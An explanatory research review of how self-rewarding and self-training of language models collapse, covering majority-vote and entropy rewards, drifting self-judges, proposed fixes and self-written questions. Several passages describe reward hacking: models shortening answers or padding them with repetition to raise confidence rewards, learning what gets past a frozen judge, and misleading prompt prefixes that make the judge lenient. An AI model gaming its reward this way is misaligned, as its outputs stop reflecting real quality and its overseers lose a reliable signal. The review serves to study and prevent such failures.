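When the team combined the most stable choices and kept training, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, about four passes through the data. They conclude that the reward itself causes the collapse and that tuning mostly changes when it happens. Their wide search makes this conclusion reasonable, but it covered small models and mathematics, and self-certainty stayed stable in many settings, though it improved the model little.

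The fall has occurred in more than one laboratory and at a range of model sizes. *Co-rewarding* (2025), which proposes a more stable voting scheme, reports a sharp decline under ordinary majority voting for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, all trained on MATH. The timing depends on the starting model. In He and colleagues' runs, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, whereas a version of the Qwen model trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. The team uses the time to collapse, which it calls the Model Collapse Step, to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B collapsed well before the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, perhaps because a larger model fits the noise in its own votes faster. What a model already knows about a subject also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason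 with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested several weak training signals, including self-generated rewards. Qwen models improved on new problems in mathematics and science, which their original training text covered well, while Llama models quickly reached their maximum reward and learned little that carried over.

### Three ways to decline

The theorem describes a model that becomes certain of its answers, but what the model writes depends on how the reward measures certainty. He and colleagues found three patterns.

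Quality declined gradually under majority voting and self-certainty, but with the best settings for each, neither reward caused full collapse within one pass through the data. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't reward the model for making individual tokens more predictable.

Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers. This reward is the product of the token probabilities, which are all below 1, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a ten-token answer scores 0.60 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.006. The easiest way to gain reward is to stop reasoning early. Averaging over the length would remove this incentive.

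However, the two entropy rewards do average over length, and they led the model to pad its answers with repeated text. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model can predict the next repetition with near certainty, so each repeated token improves the average.

Anyone monitoring a run can use these differences. A sudden drop in output length points to one kind of reward and growing repetition to another, while a majority-vote run can decline with no obvious change in style until late in the run.

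### What happens on a single problem

A model that improves early on may be correcting its mistakes, or it may be settling more consistently on answers it already preferred. To distinguish these two explanations, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time, for 25 problems drawn at random from MATH500. They used trajectory-level entropy as the reward and ran 100 updates, with eight rollouts per update. They tracked the greedy answer, which is what the model writes when it always chooses the most probable next token.

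On 22 of the 25 problems, training made the model more confident but did not change whether its greedy answer was correct. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. On the two problems that improved, the most confident of the eight rollouts was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong, so the reward usually favored correct answers. On the one that got worse, the most confident rollout alternated between right and wrong.

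A model mostly keeps its preferences on the problem it trains on, but training can change its answers to other problems. Those answers can even improve when the majority answers it trained on were wrong, which bears on the wider question of learning from judges that are often wrong.

Explaining the collapse also requires effects between problems. If the model merely settled on its initial leading answer to each question, accuracy would end at the original model's majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than the accuracy of its single answers. He and colleagues found results both above and below this prediction. After majority-vote training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 68% on those problems, though the original model's vote over 1,024 samples was right on only 51%. The leading answer must have changed on some of them, contrary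 to the theorem's first assumption. In another run, the team took one vote on each of 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates towards those fixed labels. The vote reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three competition tests fell to zero, which the single-question theorem does not predict.

### Why more training problems make it worse

He and colleagues found that more data made training less stable here, the opposite of what happens in most machine learning. They trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k containing 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 updates of 32 problems each, so a model saw each problem 600 times with the smallest subset and about once with the largest.

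Training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more showed reward hacking. When the team repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. The vote reward in the 32-problem runs rose almost to 1 early on, so too little training doesn't explain their stability. They had reached the endpoint the theorem describes, and the model could still do mathematics. Training also stayed stable when the team trained directly on 40 problems from a competition that also served as the test. Accuracy rose and stayed up on both that competition and a second one.

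He and colleagues explain this as the difference between a local and a global change in the policy. A model can memorise answers to 32 problems through small adjustments that hardly affect its behaviour elsewhere. Fitting thousands of pseudo-labels requires changing many more weights, which shifts the whole policy. As evidence, they measured the KL divergence from the original model, which after 600 steps was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

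They offer this as a hypothesis, and the measurement also fits other explanations. A collapsing model will move away from the original whatever caused the collapse, so greater divergence could be a symptom rather than the cause. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why a global change would be harmful, since training on true answers to thousands of problems changes the policy globally too, and improves it.

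### A change that every problem rewards

Ding (2026) proposes a more specific cause in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so some changes to those weights push all its answers the same way, for example towards a favourite number or a particular format. Such a change can raise the reward on every problem at once, whereas a change that affects only one problem raises the reward only on that problem.

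Ding studies this in a model simple enough to solve. Each of N problems has two possible answers, which we can call yes and no. The strength of the preference for yes on problem i is

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to that problem, v is common to all of them, and λ is the strength of the common influence. When z_i is 0 the two answers are equally likely, and when it is positive the model leans towards yes.

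Suppose half the problems lean towards yes with z = 0.5 and half towards no with z = −0.5. Training pushes each problem further in the direction it already leans, so the two halves' effects on v cancel out. Now suppose chance shifts every problem by 0.1 towards yes, to 0.6 and −0.4. With votes among three rollouts, each problem pushes v by an average of p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of yes. The yes-leaning problems now push v up by 0.067 each, while the others push it down by only 0.047. The next update therefore shifts every problem further towards yes, which increases the imbalance.

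This feedback lasts only while the problems are undecided, which in this model means p is between 0.21 and 0.79. A problem close to certainty responds less to a further push, and the common shift dies away. The outcome depends on whether the problems settle individually before the shift becomes large enough to flip half of them.

The number of problems decides this race. Each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training, so a larger dataset leaves every problem undecided for longer. The common parameter receives a push from all of them, and an imbalance in it grows at the same rate for any N. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems, roughly

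N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the initial chance shift, a is how strongly each problem leans at the start, F(a) is the average push at that point, and F* is the largest possible push. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. Fewer problems are enough to make a model collapse if it starts less certain.

Simulations with real sampling noise behaved as predicted. With λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. Models that started outside the undecided range never collapsed, even with ten times as much training. The threshold of 536 is close to the one in He and colleagues' runs only by coincidence, since Ding chose λ freely.

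Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to determine whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary version collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. A second version ran the network on the digits as given and again with the two halves swapped, then used the difference between the outputs, which cancelled anything that pushed all answers the same way. This version collapsed in none of 168 runs, with up to 2,048 problems. When Ding added a strong common bias back, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs.

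This is good evidence that a common direction can cause the collapse, at least in a small network, but collapse is harder to predict. Ding's best prediction, based on the network before it was trained on votes, was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network for which the theory predicted almost no growth of the common shift collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also tried to stop the model from giving the same answer every time by adding a bonus for keeping yes and no equally frequent. The network learned an arbitrary rule that split the answers evenly, and its accuracy stayed at chance.

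### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts expect small datasets to be safer and uncertain models to collapse sooner, but they disagree on why large datasets are dangerous. He and colleagues attribute the danger to how much training changes the model, with collapse coming when the model's confidence is no longer correlated with correctness. Ding attributes it to the direction of the change, regardless of correctness. In Ding's simulation, the model's leading answer was right on 80% of the problems at the start, but the model still abandoned those right answers for a common one. If Ding is correct, a better starting model helps because it is more certain of its answers, even if it is no more accurate.

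The local-change account favours training on few problems, whereas Ding's account allows for large datasets if developers can remove whatever shifts all answers together, or if they start with questions on which the model is already confident. Ding hasn't tested the second approach. Measurements on real language models give some support to the emphasis on direction. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the effects of wrong votes largely cancel across a batch unless they point the same way, although their training runs lasted only about 20 steps.

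Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, and one of He and colleagues' results seems to conflict with the theory. In Ding's simulations, voting among more rollouts made training safer, raising the critical number of problems from about 550 with three rollouts to 1,557 with 16. In He and colleagues' runs, more rollouts brought collapse sooner. Both results can be true, because Ding's is about the dataset size at which collapse begins and He and colleagues' is about how quickly it arrives. But a developer who added rollouts because of the simulations might only reach collapse faster.

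## How does the judge itself get worse during training?

A majority vote changes whenever the policy does, because the votes are the policy's own rollouts. In self-rewarding training, every update meant to change the model's answers also changes the weights it uses for grading.

If the judge in the shop question accepts the argument that a 20% cut and a 20% rise cancel, training makes the policy more likely to use that argument in its answers. It does this by changing weights that the model also uses to reason about percentages when it judges. In the next round, the model may both make the argument more often and accept it more readily. Its verdicts would then contain more errors, and training on them would push the weights further in the same direction.

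Here the judge's own standards shift. This is a separate problem from the one Zhou measured, where the judge was frozen and accepted more wrong answers because the answers had changed.

Ordinary self-rewarding training does little to keep those standards accurate, because its preference pairs compare answers, not verdicts. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared two measures of a Mistral-7B model's preference between answers. One was the model's verdict when asked to judge. The other was which answer's probability had risen more relative to a reference model. After each of three rounds, the two measures disagreed on about half of the newly written pairs, the rate expected by chance, so at least one of them was a poor guide to quality.

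### Self-reward fidelity

The self-reward fidelity that Zhu and colleagues use to track a judge's reliability has this formula:

fidelity = average of 1 − |o(x, y) − r(x, y)|

Here x is a question, y is an answer the current model has just written, o is the outside evaluator's score for that answer, and r is the model's own score. Both scores are between 0 and 1. If the evaluator scores an answer 0.9 and the model scores it 0.6, that answer contributes 0.7.

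With accept-or-reject verdicts, we can also write fidelity in terms of the judge's error rates, where p is the share of answers that are good:

fidelity = p × (true-positive rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Fidelity therefore depends on the answers as well as the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. Its fidelity is 89.5% when nine answers in ten are good, but 67.5% when only half are. So a fall in fidelity doesn't prove that the judge has deteriorated. An experiment needs a fixed judge for comparison to show that.

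A high fidelity score can also overstate how well the judge performs. At the start of Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, fidelity was 84.8%, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 89.9%, because the outside evaluator approved that share of the model's answers.

### What one update does to the judge

Zhu and colleagues analyse the loop by asking how an update to the answers affects a second loss, L, which measures errors in judging. If g is the gradient of the answer loss and η is the step size, the update moves the weights by −ηg. For a small step, the judging loss changes by approximately

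−η (∇L · g)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

In the first proposition, the product is positive, so a small enough step that improves the answers also improves the judging. This could explain why self-rewarding training often works at first. In the second, wrong verdicts have corrupted g so badly that the product is negative, and a small enough step makes the judging worse.

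Both propositions describe a single step on a fixed batch of data. They don't give the number of wrong verdicts needed to reverse the gradient, and low fidelity doesn't guarantee a reversal. They also don't show that one harmful step leads to another. Zhu and colleagues leave that to future work, so the evidence for a collapse over several rounds comes from their experiments.

### Flipping verdicts on purpose

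The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and questions from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers per question and judged each one safe or unsafe, and the researchers updated it with DPO. They measured answer quality as the share of answers approved by GPT-5, the outside evaluator. Without interference, quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% and fidelity from 84.8% to 91.1%, so sharing weights can help a judge that starts out good enough.

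The researchers then flipped some of the verdicts that agreed with GPT-5. Flipping 5% of them lowered the initial fidelity to 80.6%, and quality rose by only 0.3 points over three rounds. With 10% flipped, initial fidelity was 76.3% and quality fell by 6.1 points. With 15% flipped, initial fidelity was 72.1% and quality fell by 13.3 points. Correcting wrong verdicts raised final quality to as high as 95.6%.

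Wrong labels can harm training under any judge, so this doesn't yet show a loop. To isolate the loop, the team flipped verdicts only in the first round, then continued training from the same updated model in two separate runs. One run used the live judge, whose weights changed with the policy, and the other used a frozen copy of the original judge. In both runs, the policy kept learning and wrote new answers each round. The table gives the changes in answer quality in percentage points. The first-round figures were calculated by subtraction.

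| Initial fidelity | Round 1 (shared) | Rounds 2–3, live judge | Rounds 2–3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 76.3%, the first update still improved the answers despite the flipped verdicts, so a developer who checked quality after one round would have seen a gain. Almost all the damage came later, after the researchers had stopped flipping verdicts, and only with the live judge. This is good evidence that the judge's own changes amplified the initial errors.

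The flips were random, but a real judge's mistakes tend to cluster on particular kinds of answer. Clustered errors are less likely to cancel out, so they might do more harm than random ones at the same fidelity.

### Where the threshold lies

There is no single safe level of fidelity. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started the same safety task with 71.8% fidelity, and ordinary self-rewarding training cut its answer quality from 88.6% to 45.4%. The model improved only when the researchers corrected at least 30% of its wrong verdicts, which raised its initial fidelity to about 80%. When initial fidelity was between 74.6% and 77.4%, its judging could improve early on, but its answers stopped getting better.

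The threshold also depends on the task. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen-3-4B started with a fidelity of 78.5%, and its answer quality rose from 32.2% to 34.6%. On the safety task, Llama-3.1-8B barely improved when it started with a fidelity of 80.6% and got worse when it started at 76.3%. A developer couldn't safely apply a threshold measured on one model and task to another.

All these figures measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than accuracy. GPT-5 determined which answers were good, which verdicts were right and therefore which verdicts to flip. If GPT-5 and the model make the same mistake, it counts as fidelity. In one test with deliberately altered prompts, replacing GPT-5 with a small safety classifier as the final evaluator changed the measured quality by at most one point. The collapse is therefore unlikely to be specific to GPT-5's evaluations, although both evaluators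 could make the same mistakes.

### Freezing or slowing the judge

The simplest fix is to use a frozen copy of the original judge throughout training. This breaks the loop but gives up any improvement in judging. In Zhu and colleagues' unaltered safety run, the frozen judge's fidelity stayed at 84.8% while the live judge's rose to 91.1%. Final answer quality differed only slightly, at about 91.5% with the frozen judge and 92.2% with the live one.

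In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) also found little difference between a frozen judge and a live one, using Llama-3-8B and general questions. Their judge writes down what an answer lacks, and software scores the answer by how closely its meaning matches that criticism. After training, the model with a frozen judge beat the original model in 52.0% of comparisons, and the one with a live judge did so in 51.3%. Neither result was statistically significant, and training on random verdicts gave 49.9%, so the experiment gives little evidence about which judge is better.

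*Co-rewarding* takes a middle course with a slowly changing teacher. The teacher answers each question eight times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label for the policy. After each step, the method updates the teacher's weights as follows:

teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × policy

During training, α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. At 0.99, the teacher's weights are an average of roughly the last 100 versions of the policy, and at 0.9999, of roughly the last 10,000. Since the plotted runs last only about 300 steps, the teacher is nearly frozen by the end.

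This separation prevented the collapse seen under ordinary majority voting. After training on competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 91.9% on GSM8K with the slow teacher and 64.1% with ordinary voting. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the accuracy of the teacher's pseudo-labels rose steadily, whereas under ordinary voting it rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. Training on true answers was still much better on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the 8B model scored 24.6% with true answers and 16.4% with the teacher. A slow teacher still follows the policy, so it could absorb the same errors over a much longer run.

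### Checking the judge against itself

Instead of changing how fast the judge moves, Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, reduce the weight of verdicts that change between rounds. The current model and the previous round's model each rank the same five answers. The rankings come from the models' probabilities, because models of about 7 billion parameters proved poor at judging when asked directly. The method then calculates C, the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order. Five answers make ten pairs, so agreement on eight gives C = 0.8. After averaging C over all questions, it trains on

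C × (loss for the preferred order) + (1 − C) × (loss for the reverse order)

When C is 1, this is ordinary DPO. When C is 0.5, it pulls the model towards having no preference between the two answers.

With Llama-2, two rounds of plain self-rewarding training lowered average accuracy on five tests from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. With the stronger Llama-3, plain training raised average accuracy from 80.2% to 80.7%, and CREAM raised it to 83.4%.

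However, two versions of a model can agree and both be wrong. The CREAM models ranked at most 70% of pairs correctly, yet by the last round, successive versions of Llama-3 agreed on 92% of pairs. By then the method hardly softened the labels, so errors that both versions made received almost full weight. When Zhu and colleagues tried CREAM on Llama-3.2-3B, quality still fell from 88.6% to 56.4%, though plain training lowered it further, to 45.4%.

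*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the model's judging directly. The model scores each answer 11 times, and for each question the method selects the answer whose scores vary most. The same model then acts as a "meta-judge" and compares its verdicts on that answer. The better and worse verdicts form a preference pair for training it to judge. Over four rounds, the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without the meta-judge reached 35.5%.

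The judge also improved, but not by much. Excluding ties, its agreement with GPT-4's rankings of 170 pairs of answers rose from 51.8% to 59.5%, compared with 53.1% without the meta-judge. Its agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the gain didn't last.

The meta-judge became biased toward higher scores, preferring the verdict with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones. Adding a meta-judge had not solved the problem of biased judgment, because nothing outside the model checked the meta-judge. The researchers trained the judging only in the first two rounds and trained only the answers after that.

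### Removing the part of an update that alters verdicts

Zhu and colleagues' own fix, Projection Decoupling, lets the judge and policy share weights but limits how much each update changes the judging. It starts with 16 probes, each a question from the training set paired with the initial model's answer. For each probe, it computes the log-probability of the verdict "safe" minus that of "unsafe". The gradient of this difference shows which changes to the weights would move the verdict most.

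Together, the 16 gradients span a small set of directions in the space of all possible weight changes. If Q is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, and Δ is the update that training would normally make, the method applies

Δ − α Q(QᵀΔ)

The term Q(QᵀΔ) is the part of the update that would change the probe verdicts. With α = 0.5, the method removes half of that part and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. It recomputes the gradients at the start of each round and needs no outside labels.

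On unaltered prompts, Projection Decoupling greatly reduced the damage to Llama-3.2-3B. After three rounds, the model's answer quality was 84.4% with the method and 45.4% without it, and its fidelity was 67.9% with the method and 44.4% without it. Even with the method, both scores ended below their starting values of 88.6% and 71.8%, so self-training still wasn't useful for this model. For the three stronger models, which improved without it, the method lowered final quality by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. It also helped when the researchers altered the prompts to cause collapse, but in that test, on Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the judge worked better.

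The extra computation added 58 seconds to a round of about 40 minutes, or 2.4%. Peak GPU memory rose by 4.2 GB and ordinary memory by almost 13 GB. The method also can't distinguish a change that would improve the judge from one that would harm it. Zhu and colleagues used labelled examples to examine what it removed from Llama-3.1-8B's updates in the third round of ordinary training. Measured by squared length, 45% of what it removed would have made the judging better, 40% would have made it worse, and the rest was unclear. Raising α to 1, its full strength, made the method behave much like a frozen judge, lowering final fidelity from 89.9% to about 84.9%, almost exactly its starting value.

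The probes also have to resemble the training task. Probes drawn from the safety data gave much less protection when the model trained on general knowledge or science questions.

### When the answers outgrow a frozen judge

Freezing a judge keeps its standards from drifting, but it then can't learn to recognise new kinds of error. The policy can still learn what gets past the judge, as it did in Zhou's experiment. Zhu and colleagues' frozen judge held up well over three rounds, but its task was easier because nine in ten answers were good from the start.

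Even without reward hacking, a frozen judge becomes less useful as the policy improves. Suppose its chance of picking the better of two answers is σ(d), where d is the difference in their quality and σ is the function used earlier for reward models. If early answers typically differ by 2 units and later ones by only 0.5, the judge's accuracy falls from 88% to 62%. The judge hasn't changed, but its verdicts are noisier because the comparisons are harder.

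The slow-teacher experiments show how this limits learning. When *Co-rewarding* stopped updating the teacher, the accuracy of its pseudo-labels stayed nearly flat. Qwen3-8B-Base then scored 88.4% on GSM8K, compared with 94.0% when the teacher was updated, and its scores on most other tests fell by less. *RecurSE* (2026) found a similar limit when it trained a model to judge answers against rubrics while a second role, the checker, audited the judge's reasoning. A frozen checker stopped helping early, but the judge kept improving with a checker that shared its changing weights. A larger external checker with 27 billion parameters did well on one hard test, but the judge trained with it scored 79.8% on HealthBench, compared with 85.9% for the judge trained with the shared-weight checker.

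A judge that adapts to the policy can also become more accurate overall. In *J-Zero* (2026), one role writes tasks, another answers them and a third judges the answers. As the judge adapted, its accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of picking the better answer, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, with the largest gains on hard comparisons. This judge was already very accurate, so the result fits the finding that an adapting judge helps when it starts out accurate. It doesn't show that a weak judge could train itself to the same level.

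When a policy becomes too capable for a frozen judge to assess reliably, the developer needs a new judge and evidence that it is better. Agreement with the old judge can't provide that evidence, because a better judge should disagree with the old one on the answers the old one got wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, favours updating the judge alongside the policy, but reports that rewards generated entirely by the model often fail to produce a reliable internal judge. It concludes that developers still need human preference data from outside the training loop.

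## What do low-quality prompts and contexts do?

A judge's reliability depends on the questions as well as the answers, so a developer can make a working judge unreliable just by changing the questions. Poor questions harm a model through training. The rest of the model's input matters too, including its own notes and earlier mistakes, and poor notes can make it worse at a task without changing its weights.

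### Changing only the prompts

Zhu and colleagues ran two stress tests on self-rewarding training that changed only the prompts. In the first, they favoured ordinary questions from the training dataset on which the model's verdicts disagreed most with GPT-5's. In the second, they put a short misleading prefix before each question, which led the model, but not GPT-5, to judge the model's answers more favourably. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5 approved before training and after three rounds.

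| Model and task | Start | Ordinary prompts | Hard-to-judge questions | Misleading prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 88.6% | 45.4% | 39.9% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 89.9% | 92.2% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, general knowledge | 62.4% | 69.6% | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B, school science | 32.2% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 26.5% |

The first row is the weakest evidence that prompts matter, even though it has the lowest scores on the safety task. Ordinary training had already lowered the 3B model's score by 43 points, and the altered prompts lowered it by only another 6 and 13. The other rows are better evidence because ordinary prompts improved those models. For Llama-3.1-8B, changing only the questions turned a 2-point gain into a 15-point loss. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 86.6% to 90.1% on the safety task with ordinary prompts but fell to about 51% with the prefixes.

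Much of the damage came from changes in the judge. In its first round on hard-to-judge questions, Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.5 points whether the judge was live or frozen. Over the next two rounds, it lost another 12.9 points with the live judge and gained 0.3 with the frozen one. The prefixes caused a larger first-round drop, about 9 points, but quality again kept falling only with the live judge.

Hard-to-judge questions also changed how the updates affected the judge. With these questions, 76% of what Projection Decoupling removed from the updates would have made the judging worse, compared with 40% for ordinary prompts.

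Freezing the judge doesn't always prevent the loss. On hard-to-judge questions, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 86.6% to 79.1% in one round with a frozen judge and had recovered only to 79.4% by the third.

These tests were deliberately adversarial, and few developers would use a stronger model's verdicts to find the questions their own judge gets wrong. But Zhu and colleagues also tried a version that needed no outside evaluator and favoured questions on which the model's own verdicts were least certain. Its effect was weaker, but it is closer to ordinary practice, since developers often want to train a model on questions it finds uncertain.

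### When a model writes its own questions

R-Zero, a self-training method from 2025, seeks out questions that its model answers inconsistently. It starts with two copies of the model, a questioner and a solver. The questioner writes mathematics problems, and the solver answers each one several times. The questioner's reward is highest when exactly half of the solver's answers agree, because such questions should be neither too easy nor too hard. The solver then trains on questions where agreement was between 30% and 80%, using its own majority answer as the pseudo-label. The two copies take turns training, without any supplied questions or answers.

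But a broken question can also split the vote. Suppose the questioner writes: "A shop cuts a price by 20% and later raises it. How does the final price compare with the original?" The question omits the size of the rise. Half the solver's rollouts might assume 20% and answer "4% lower", while the others assume different figures. The questioner then earns the highest possible reward for difficulty, and the solver learns that "4% lower" is correct.

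Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, measured how often this kind of failure occurs. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to check 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds. The share it judged well posed fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, 27.6% were well posed. These figures imply that an ill-posed question was about 1.7 times as likely as a well-posed one to pass the filter, which was meant to select useful questions.

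To test whether the bad questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were ill posed in the original version, and GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them in the other. The model averaged 46.2% on seven mathematics tests before training, 46.5% after training on the original set, and 49.9% after training on the repaired set. The bad questions therefore removed nearly all the benefit of training, though the repairs may have helped in other ways too, since a much stronger model wrote them.

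Even a well-posed question can be too hard for the solver. If half the rollouts agree on a wrong answer, the question earns the same reward as one where half agree on the right answer. If GPT-5.6 Sol's assessments are correct, at most about 28% of the solver's training examples in round five had a correct label, and the true figure was probably lower because the counts of valid questions don't account for this error.

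The questions are also repetitive. In a sample of 200 filtered questions from round five, the three most common types of problem made up 59.5%. R-Zero is meant to discourage repetition by grouping questions by the words they share and penalising each one by its group's size divided by the batch size. But the questioner can repeat a problem with different wording or notation, and the measure split the most common type into 22 groups. For example, if 110 questions in a batch of 500 set the same problem, each receives a penalty of 0.22 when they all fall into one group, but only 0.01 when they are split evenly into 22. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that the variety of the questioner's output stagnates early and that standard word-based measures don't detect this.

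These problems eventually reversed R-Zero's gains. Its average on the seven tests peaked at 49.1% in round three and fell to 34.6% by round ten, 11.6 points below the untrained model's. *R-Diverse* (2026) likewise reports that R-Zero usually levels off or declines after three rounds, and that more varied questions kept its own model improving for five rounds.

Li and colleagues' alternative, R-Quest, checks questions before rewarding them. The solver first learns to reply "invalid" to flawed questions, and the questioner loses reward when most of the solver's replies are "invalid". A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others from the same batch and rejects it if any is essentially the same problem. A question that matches 10% of the batch has a 43% chance of passing, and one that matches 30% has a 6% chance. R-Quest's best result was 51.9%, in round ten.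 It depends on outside help, because GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples used to teach the solver to recognise flawed questions, and the solver reviews some of them in every round.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the questioner a few human-written examples and trains the solver on questions of middling difficulty, some written by humans and some by machines. The human questions guarantee that some of the training questions are well-posed, but a difficulty filter alone still can't separate hard machine-written questions from broken ones.

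Training on self-written questions doesn't always lead to collapse. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents on tasks that a model writes, found large early gains followed by little or no further improvement. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that works with images and text was still improving in round five. Its 8-billion-parameter version had risen from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics by round three, when R-Zero peaked. These results suggest that the decline depends on the task and method, though a run that hasn't declined after five rounds could still do so later.

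*G-Zero* (2026) extends self-written questions to open-ended tasks, where there may be no single answer to vote on. A proposer writes a question and a hint, and a generator answers with and without the hint. DPO then trains the generator to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint. The method filters these pairs using a score computed from the models themselves, but no outside check confirms that the hint helped. If the proposer wrote a hint that the shop's two price changes cancel, DPO could train the generator to prefer the wrong answer.

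### Prompts with the same beginning

Training prompts can be too alike even when they record real events. The reinforcement-learning data in *Qwen-AgentWorld* consists of recorded sessions between agents and computer systems, averaging 13 turns and about 19,000 tokens. Each turn can serve as a training sample, with everything before it as the prompt. When the team took several samples from each session, their prompts shared a long opening, and training collapsed quickly. Using only one turn from each session fixed the collapse.

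The team links this to the "Echo Trap", in which rewards stop varying and the policy degenerates. Ding's account of self-training suggests another possible cause, which the team didn't test. Near-identical prompts tend to push the weights in similar directions, so an error they share is less likely to cancel out across a batch. In either case, thousands of samples may contain far fewer independent examples.

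### How working notes collapse

Some agents keep notes on what has worked and read them before each new task, so context collapse can harm every task that follows.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an extreme case on AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After each task, the model rewrote its notes in full. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. The agent scored 63.7% without any notes, so it did worse with the compressed notes than with none. This is one case with one note-keeping method, although Zhang and colleagues see the risk as common to all methods that rewrite everything at once.

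Full rewriting is risky because each version replaces the last, so the next rewrite can't recover what the last one left out. If every rewrite kept 99% of the useful entries, only about 55% would survive 60 rewrites. In the AppWorld case, almost everything disappeared in one step.

ACE, a method from Zhang and colleagues, fixes this by editing individual notes instead of rewriting the whole document. The notes are a list of short items, each with an identifier and counters for how often the model found it helpful or harmful. After each task, the model examines what worked and what failed, then proposes a few additions or changes. Ordinary software merges these into the list, and a separate step removes near-duplicates. A bad edit can therefore damage one item without erasing the rest.

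ACE improved accuracy on AppWorld by up to 17.1% without labelled answers. It learned from the results of running the agent's code, which are harder to game than a judge's opinion. Where no such feedback exists, itemised notes may be less useful, because preserving a note doesn't make it true. The counters also depend on the model's own ratings of which notes helped, so a plausible but false note could stay on the list for a long time.

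### When mistakes stay in the context

Even a complete and accurate record of a model's work can cause trouble if it contains the model's mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs almost no planning. The model receives a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

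To separate the effect of past errors from that of a long context, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

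Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training on next-token prediction, since the most likely continuation of a text full of errors may be another error. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, got worse as the researchers added errors to it.

A small loss of accuracy can greatly shorten the tasks that a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

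ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, this is about 69 steps, and at 98% it is about 34. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but with self-conditioning, accuracy falls as mistakes accumulate.

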